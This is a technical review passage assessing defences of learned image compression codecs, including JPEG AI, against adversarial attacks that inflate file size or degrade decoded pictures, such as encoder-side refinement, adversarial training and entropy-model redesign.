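Refinement greatly improves picture quality, but the reduction in file size comes mostly from one codec, DCAE. On the other four, refinement removed only about a quarter of the attacked bitrate, and a Kodak photograph at 14.5 bpp still takes about 710 kilobytes. Even DCAE's 1.10 bpp may be ten times its normal rate, since clean photographs took about 0.11 bpp in the group's study of chosen-picture attacks. A service that uses refinement therefore still needs a limit on file size.

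### What does 25 dB mean here?

The paper doesn't specify which picture it used as the reference for PSNR, and the meaning of the result depends on that choice. The attacker's objective compares the output with the clean original x, while the refinement compares it with the attacked picture x'.

If the PSNR is measured against the clean image x, it includes the attacker's noise. A perturbation that uses the full 16/255 at every pixel puts the input at 24 dB, so even a perfect codec would score 24 dB. An average of 25 dB could then mean that refinement had removed nearly all the damage the codec would have added. If the reference is the attacked image x', the same 25 dB means that the codec typically changed pixels by 14 levels, a visible error. Reporting the PSNR between x and x' would have helped to distinguish these cases.

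The step size raises another doubt. Each of the 400 steps moved a pixel value by one four-hundredth of the budget, so a pixel starting at its original value could reach the limit only if every step went the same way. If 60% of the steps went one way and 40% the other, its net change would be a fifth of the budget. Song and colleagues used steps that could together cover 25 times the budget.

Such small steps were enough to ruin pictures from the undefended codecs, but they may weaken the attack more when the defence is on. Refinement starts from fresh random noise each time, which can make the attacker's gradient change direction from step to step. Liang and colleagues don't describe averaging the gradient over several random starts, which an EoT attack would do. A stronger test would average over perhaps ten starts per step, try several larger step sizes, and keep the most damaging result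 for each picture.

Their Carlini–Wagner attack offers some reassurance because it lacks the same limit on movement. It used BPDA gradients to target file size and picture quality together over 1,000 steps. At the attack's strongest setting, refinement raised the average PSNR from 7.59 to 26.71 dB and halved the bitrate from 15.19 to 7.58 bpp. Refinement therefore probably makes attacks on picture quality much harder, although the exact figures may overstate the benefit.

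### Protecting a classifier

Refinement towards the received picture can't remove a perturbation that the codec copies faithfully but that misleads a classifier. For this case, Liang and colleagues add the classifier's loss to the refinement loss. The encoder then searches for a version of the picture that compresses well and is classified correctly after decoding.

Against PGD with a budget of 8/255 and BPDA gradients, average accuracy rose from 0.4% to 28.1%. The strongest refinement tested gave the best result. It could change a pixel value by 15 levels, nearly twice the attacker's budget. This is a real improvement, but accuracy is still too low for the defence to be usable in a camera that has to detect pedestrians.

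The method also requires the correct label. The paper doesn't say where this label comes from, but the formula for the extra term contains only the received picture and the refinement, which suggests that the encoder uses the label the classifier gives the picture before compression. That label was correct in these tests because the attack was designed to cause errors only after compression. If an attacker made the classifier mislabel the uploaded picture itself, the defence would help preserve the wrong label. If the experiments used the true labels rather than the classifier's, they gave the defence information that no real encoder has.

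The defence would also be harder to use in a photo service, which rarely knows which recognition models its users will run. It better suits a closed system, such as a camera whose maker chose the detector.

### Chosen pictures, tested without an informed attacker

Liang and colleagues also tried refinement on attacks that make one photograph decode as another. Here the attacker didn't know about the defence. They included a control that adds random noise of the same strength but takes no gradient step. A higher PSNR means that the attack did less to change the picture:

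| Codec | PSNR: no defence / noise / refinement | Bits per pixel: no defence / noise / refinement |
|---|---|---|
| DCAE | 13.0 / 19.1 / 21.7 dB | 1.31 / 0.29 / 0.14 |
| CCA | 15.7 / 21.5 / 24.4 dB | 4.08 / 3.75 / 1.97 |
| HiFi-VRIC | 12.6 / 16.5 / 24.0 dB | 11.15 / 9.72 / 6.24 |

Noise alone accounts for about 70% of the improvement in PSNR on DCAE and CCA, but only a third on HiFi-VRIC. The gradient step improves on noise alone for all three codecs, especially in file size. Much of the protection still comes from how fragile these attacks are. An attacker who expected the noise could train the perturbation to tolerate it, as the same group did with JPEG compression.

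Liang and colleagues did not test an informed attacker because the attack typically needs tens of thousands of steps. That is a fair reason for DCAE and CCA, which took 40,000 steps in their earlier work, but it is less convincing for HiFi-VRIC, which took 5,000. Attacking 22 photographs at 5,000 steps each would take 110,000 steps, whereas the Unroll tests on picture quality alone took 288,000 (400 steps on 24 photographs, at six budgets, for five codecs). BPDA steps also take less compute than Unroll steps, so a test on HiFi-VRIC seems feasible.

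### The cost of refinement and its fit with JPEG AI

Liang and colleagues call their method efficient but give no encoding times. With one refinement step, it runs an encoding, a decoding, a backward pass through both networks and a final encoding. If the encoder and decoder networks take equally long, and a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, this is roughly seven times the network computation of ordinary encoding, or ten times with the check that protects clean pictures. Total encoding time would grow by a smaller factor on codecs where entropy coding is the slow part.

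A photo service could do this more easily than a phone. The backward pass also has to store the intermediate results of every layer, and JPEG AI already had one of the highest memory requirements in the benchmark. An encoder could save time by refining only pictures whose estimated size or error looks abnormal, but an attacker would then try to stay just below the threshold.

JPEG AI suits refinement well because the standard does not prescribe an encoder, and every existing decoder could read the refined file. Two-way compression would need an extra field identifying the transform the receiver must reverse, and software that ignored the field would show the picture turned, stretched or shifted. Neither Song and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues tested JPEG AI, so it is unknown how much either defence would help.

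## Retraining or redesigning the codec

Processing added around a codec leaves its weaknesses in place. Developers can instead train the codec on adversarial images or replace the parts that amplify perturbations.

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min_θ average over x of { max_‖δ‖≤ε [ R(x + δ) + λ · D(C(x + δ), t) ] },

where t is the picture that the codec should output. The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so developers run a short attack on a few pictures, take one training step on the results and repeat. Each attack has to use the latest weights, which makes this kind of training slow.

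### Choosing the target

The target t can be the attacked input x' or the clean original x. If the target is x', the codec learns to reproduce its input, as usual. If it is x, the codec also has to remove the perturbation, although it can't always distinguish a faint adversarial pattern from real detail.

The difference matters more at larger budgets. A codec that copied every attacked input perfectly would have no error against x', but its error against x would equal the perturbation. Its mean squared error against x would be 6.5 for a 40 dB perturbation and 65 for a 30 dB one. The 30 dB figure is several times the error of a good high-bitrate codec on a clean picture.

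Kurihara and Sun, in *Efficient Adversarial Attack and Training on Learned Image Compression* (2025), compared these two targets and a third, the codec's own reconstruction of the clean picture. They trained on clean and attacked pictures together. These are their results for the 2018 hyperprior codec at its highest quality level. The cost is the bitrate plus 0.18 times the mean squared error against the clean original, so lower is better:

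| Training target | Clean picture | Total-damage attack | FTDA objective | File-size attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 2.69 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 13.5 |
| Clean original, x | 2.88 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| Attacked input, x' | 2.72 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 12.4 |
| Clean reconstruction, C(x) | 3.79 | 15.8 | 10.1 | 5.0 |

Training the codec to reproduce the clean original gives the best balance between robustness and performance on clean pictures. Training it to reproduce the attacked input harms performance on clean pictures least, but barely reduces the file growth that attacks cause. Training it towards C(x), its own reconstruction of the clean original, harms that performance most, perhaps because the codec can make its reconstructions of the clean and attacked pictures more alike by discarding detail from both.

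The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training target, because Kurihara and Sun also changed the attack used in training. The codec trained to reproduce x' was trained against the weakest of the three attacks. The score also favours the clean target, since it measures error against x.

Much of the remaining rate-distortion loss of about 12 may come from the attacker's noise. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 7.65 levels. If it changed every value by that much, even a perfect copy of the attacked picture would have a loss of 10.5 plus its bitrate.

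Lu and colleagues trained their small open codec, TinyLIC, in two ways. One version was trained to reproduce the clean source, and the other to keep its output consistent with the output from a randomly noisy reference. On clean Kodak photographs, the first version's bit rate relative to VVC was about 1.2 percentage points higher than that of the same codec without robust training, and the second version's was only 0.2 points higher. These figures don't measure how much protection the training gives.

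### Fine-tuning an existing codec

Chen and Ma started from trained codecs and used the attacked input as the reconstruction target. In each of 1,000 rounds, they took eight crops of 256 × 256 pixels, attacked them with 300 steps of FTDA and updated the encoder and decoder on the results. Each round of attacks took about 22 seconds on a consumer graphics card, so all the attacks together took about six hours.

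They trained with perturbations at 40 dB and tested at the same strength. These are the average ΔPSNR values, in dB, over six quality levels and codecs trained for both MSE and MS-SSIM. The table includes the eight-version self-ensemble for comparison:

| Codec | No defence | Self-ensemble | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballé2016 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| 2018 hyperprior codec | 13.8 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
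| MBT-2018 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Cheng2020 | 16.1 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 9.1 |

Fine-tuning helped every codec but made none of them robust. The 2018 hyperprior codec enlarged the perturbation's squared error by a factor of 24 before fine-tuning and by a factor of nearly ten afterward. The growth in file size under attack fell most for Cheng2020, from an average of 63% to 13%.

At this training strength, clean pictures compressed about as well as before. Training with perturbations at 30 dB gave more protection but made clean compression much worse, especially at high bitrates. This fits the choice of target, since a codec trained to reproduce strong noise has to use bits and network capacity on it.

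Fine-tuning also reduced the damage from repeated compression, a problem that involves no attacker. After 50 rounds, images from the fine-tuned hyperprior codec were far less damaged than those from the original codec. The self-ensemble helped only a little.

### Distillation and cheaper training

Knowledge distillation trains one network to match the outputs or internal values of another. Cao and colleagues combined it with adversarial training in 2024, as Lu and colleagues note. The original codec could serve as a teacher on clean pictures, so that the fine-tuned copy doesn't drift too far from it. According to Wu and colleagues, the Cao group's experiments included attacks on either file size or distortion that held the other constant. A distilled codec would still need testing against attacks on both at once.

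Kurihara and Sun cut the cost of training more directly. They reduced each attack from 40 steps to 5, then also froze everything except the synthesis transform. The table gives the cost under the total-damage attack:

| Codec and quality level | No defence | Full training | 5 steps | 5 steps, synthesis transform only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised, level 8 | 33.3 | 12.84 | 12.94 | 13.07 |
| Hyperprior, level 8 | 25.7 | 12.29 | 12.56 | 12.75 |
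| Factorised, level 2 | 0.859 | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.814 |
| Hyperprior, level 2 | 0.704 | 0.674 | 0.688 | 0.707 |

For the factorised codec at level 8, the two shortcuts cut training time by 82.9%, from 16 hours to under 3, and kept almost all the protection. The shorter attacks account for nearly all of that reduction (80.5 percentage points).

In Kurihara and Sun's results for quality level 2, freezing the other parts lost more than half of the factorised codec's gain and left the hyperprior codec marginally worse than with no defence. These results don't support their description of the method as consistently effective at both quality levels. Training the whole codec with 5 steps is the safer way to reduce computation.

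Training only the synthesis transform also doesn't protect against perturbations that inflate the file. The encoder and entropy model determine the file's size, and this training leaves them unchanged, so a perturbation will inflate the file by the same amount as before.

### When the attacker starts again

Fine-tuning a codec changes its gradients, so perturbations computed on the old weights may fail simply because they don't transfer. A fair test has to compute new perturbations on the fine-tuned weights.

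Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression*, trained each codec alternately on clean and attacked pictures. The attack used 40 steps of PGD and a budget of 0.03. On the high-quality anchor version of Cheng2020, it reduced PSNR by 62% before this training, from about 35 to 13.5 dB. After training, a fresh attack reduced PSNR by only 12%. On low-quality MBT-2018, training cut file growth under a fresh attack from a factor of 19 to 1.44.

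Much of the protection therefore remained, but the codecs performed much worse on clean pictures. Their rate-distortion loss, which combines bitrate and error, rose by 54% for Cheng2020 and 34% for MBT-2018. The retrained MBT-2018 even had a slightly lower loss on attacked pictures than on clean ones, which suggests that the training had shifted it too far towards the attacker's noise.

Wu and colleagues tested their white-box attacks on eight codecs before and after 1,000 rounds of training on clean and attacked pictures. Before this training, the attacks added 0.30 to 12.5 bpp and a mean squared error of 180 to 2,158. Afterward, they added 0.19 to 0.51 bpp and an error of 86 to 147. Part of that remaining error may be the perturbation itself. All eight codecs became worse at compressing clean pictures.

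The training attacks need to cover both kinds of damage. These are the average increases in bpp and in mean squared error after three kinds of training, always tested with the full range of attacks:

| Codec | Trained on file-size attacks | Trained on quality attacks | Trained on mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBT-2018 | 0.38 bpp, 158 | 3.75 bpp, 76 | 0.51 bpp, 90 |
| HiFi-VRIC | 0.27 bpp, 144 | 6.87 bpp, 258 | 0.38 bpp, 88 |
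| Zou2022 | 0.41 bpp, 130 | 2.62 bpp, 92 | 0.38 bpp, 92 |
| Song2021 | 0.43 bpp, 608 | 1.03 bpp, 1,065 | 0.29 bpp, 99 |

A codec trained only against quality attacks can still produce huge files.

Both studies tested with the same type of attack and the same budget as in training. An attacker could use more steps, a larger budget or a different method, and training might also have caused gradient masking, so the measured protection is probably an upper estimate.

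Independent tests would help, but they require the retrained weights. In March 2026, Bychkov and colleagues reported that they had found no public weights for an adversarially trained codec, although Chen and Ma had announced that all their materials were public. TinyLIC, which appeared later that year, is the most likely source of such weights. Lu and colleagues present it as an open benchmark that includes robust training, but testers would need to confirm that the download contains the robustly trained weights as well as the code.

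### How a context model spreads an error

Changing the entropy model is another way to limit file growth. With a context model, the prediction for latent value i has the form

(μᵢ, σᵢ) = h(hyperprior, earlier values near i),

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and spread of the predicted bell curve. Liu and colleagues note that the window normally covers 5 × 5 positions. Twelve of these come earlier in the coding order, so each position also affects the predictions for up to 12 later ones.

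Suppose the 12 later values are all 0, and the model predicts 0 for each with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each value then takes 0.145 bits to encode. If one altered neighbour shifts all 12 predictions to 1, each value takes 4.4 bits, so that single change adds about 51 bits across the 12 values.

In a codec that rounds the latent values themselves, the encoder's error doesn't spread to later values. Wrong predictions only increase the number of bits needed to code them. JPEG AI rounds only the remainders, so a wrong prediction can also change the value the decoder rebuilds, and later predictions use that value. Because JPEG AI has four passes, such an error can affect at most three further passes, a limit that doesn't apply to a codec that processes positions one by one.

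### Is the context model the main weakness?

Wu and colleagues tested this by attacking file size, then replacing one input to the entropy calculation at a time with its clean version. These are the resulting bitrates, in bpp:

| Codec | Everything attacked | Clean hyperprior | Clean context | Clean latent values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBT-2018 | 13.7 | 0.84 | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| HiFi-VRIC | 16.6 | 0.67 | 16.7 | 16.6 |
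| Zou2022 | 20.0 | 3.6 | 18.1 | 19.9 |
| Cheng2020 (attention) | 3.5 | 0.77 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 2018 hyperprior codec | 3.4 | 1.8 | – | 1.7 |

Restoring the hyperprior removed most of the growth on the first four codecs, while restoring the context removed almost none of it. On MBT-2018, the attacked hyperprior moved the predicted means an average of 36 units away from the latent values. At that distance, the clean values are as unlikely as the attacked ones, and accurate neighbours can't correct the prediction.

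Removing the context model is an unreliable fix. In Liu and colleagues' attack, the context model made MBT-2018's files much larger at the lowest quality but smaller at the second-highest. Removing it also makes clean files larger. When Lu and colleagues removed TinyLIC's context model and trained the codec to tolerate lost packets, the codec's bitrate relative to VVC rose by about 10 percentage points.

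### A factorised codec with attention

Liu and colleagues also removed the hyperprior. Their design, factorAtn, uses the fixed probabilities of the factorised codec and adds two attention modules to each of the analysis and synthesis transforms. These modules strengthen or weaken features depending on the picture, and are simpler than the self-attention in transformers.

Under the white-box attack on file size, factorAtn's files grew by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6. The plain factorised codec's files grew slightly less at every quality level, by 1.6 to 2.5. FactorAtn's attacked files were a few per cent smaller than the plain codec's only because its clean files were smaller. The robustness seems to come from the factorised entropy model, while attention improves compression, although Liu and colleagues credit attention with improving robustness.

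Liu and colleagues judged compression by dividing PSNR by bitrate, which flatters codecs that produce small files of lower quality. A comparison at nearly equal quality gives a clearer picture of the trade-off:

| Codec | PSNR, clean | Bitrate, clean | Bitrate, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| factorAtn, level 6 | 35.05 dB | 0.897 bpp | 2.38 bpp |
| MBT-2018, level 5 | 35.09 dB | 0.639 bpp | 14.47 bpp |

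FactorAtn avoids much larger files under attack, but it needs 40% more space for every clean picture. For a storage service with no limit on file size, it would save space overall only if attacks made up more than about 2% of uploads. Keeping MBT-2018 and limiting its file sizes would usually use less space than FactorAtn.

A factorised entropy model doesn't protect the picture either, since Ballé2016, which has one, suffered the worst distortion in Wu and colleagues' tests. They traced distortion mainly to a decoder layer called inverse generalised divisive normalisation (IGDN), which multiplies each feature by

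√(β + γ₁v₁² + γ₂v₂² + …),

where the v values are the features at the same position, and β and the γ values are learned constants. When the features are large, doubling them all roughly quadruples the output, so the layer can enlarge an error that earlier layers have already made bigger.

HiFi-VRIC and Zou2022, the two codecs without IGDN, had the least distortion under attack. But they differ from the others in many other ways. A direct test of IGDN's effect would be to replace it in one codec, retrain that codec, and compare the two versions under attacks tuned to each.

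### What a fixed standard leaves open

Every study above that retrained a codec changed its decoder, which is a problem for JPEG AI because the standard specifies the decoder's weights. New weights in the entropy model would change the probabilities and make existing files undecodable. A decoder with a retrained synthesis transform could still read the files, but its pictures would probably differ by more than the small deviations the standard accepts.

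| Part of JPEG AI | Can a vendor change it? |
|---|---|
| Analysis transform and the network that computes the hyperprior | Yes |
| Choice of bitrate, optional tools and preprocessing | Yes, within the standard's syntax and limits |
| Hyperprior decoder, context model and probability tables | No |
| Synthesis transforms | No, though a decoder may use any of the three that the file permits |

A vendor could therefore run adversarial training with the decoder and entropy model frozen. In principle, there is room for a robust encoder. If it stored an attacked picture x' as the file for the clean original x, the file would have its normal size, and the output would satisfy

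‖C(x) − x'‖ ≤ ‖C(x) − x‖ + ‖δ‖.

The error would be at most the ordinary compression error plus the perturbation. The encoder would have to learn to find such a file from x' alone. The backdoor experiments show how much a codec's behaviour can change when only the encoder is retrained.

Wu and colleagues' replacement test is more encouraging, because substituting a clean hyperprior removed most of the file growth on four codecs. The encoder computes the hyperprior, so a vendor can change that computation without changing the decoder. A more robust encoder could search for a better hyperprior before writing the file. None of these retraining studies included JPEG AI, so its developers would have to measure how much protection an encoder can provide with the published decoder, and how many bits it would add to files of clean pictures.
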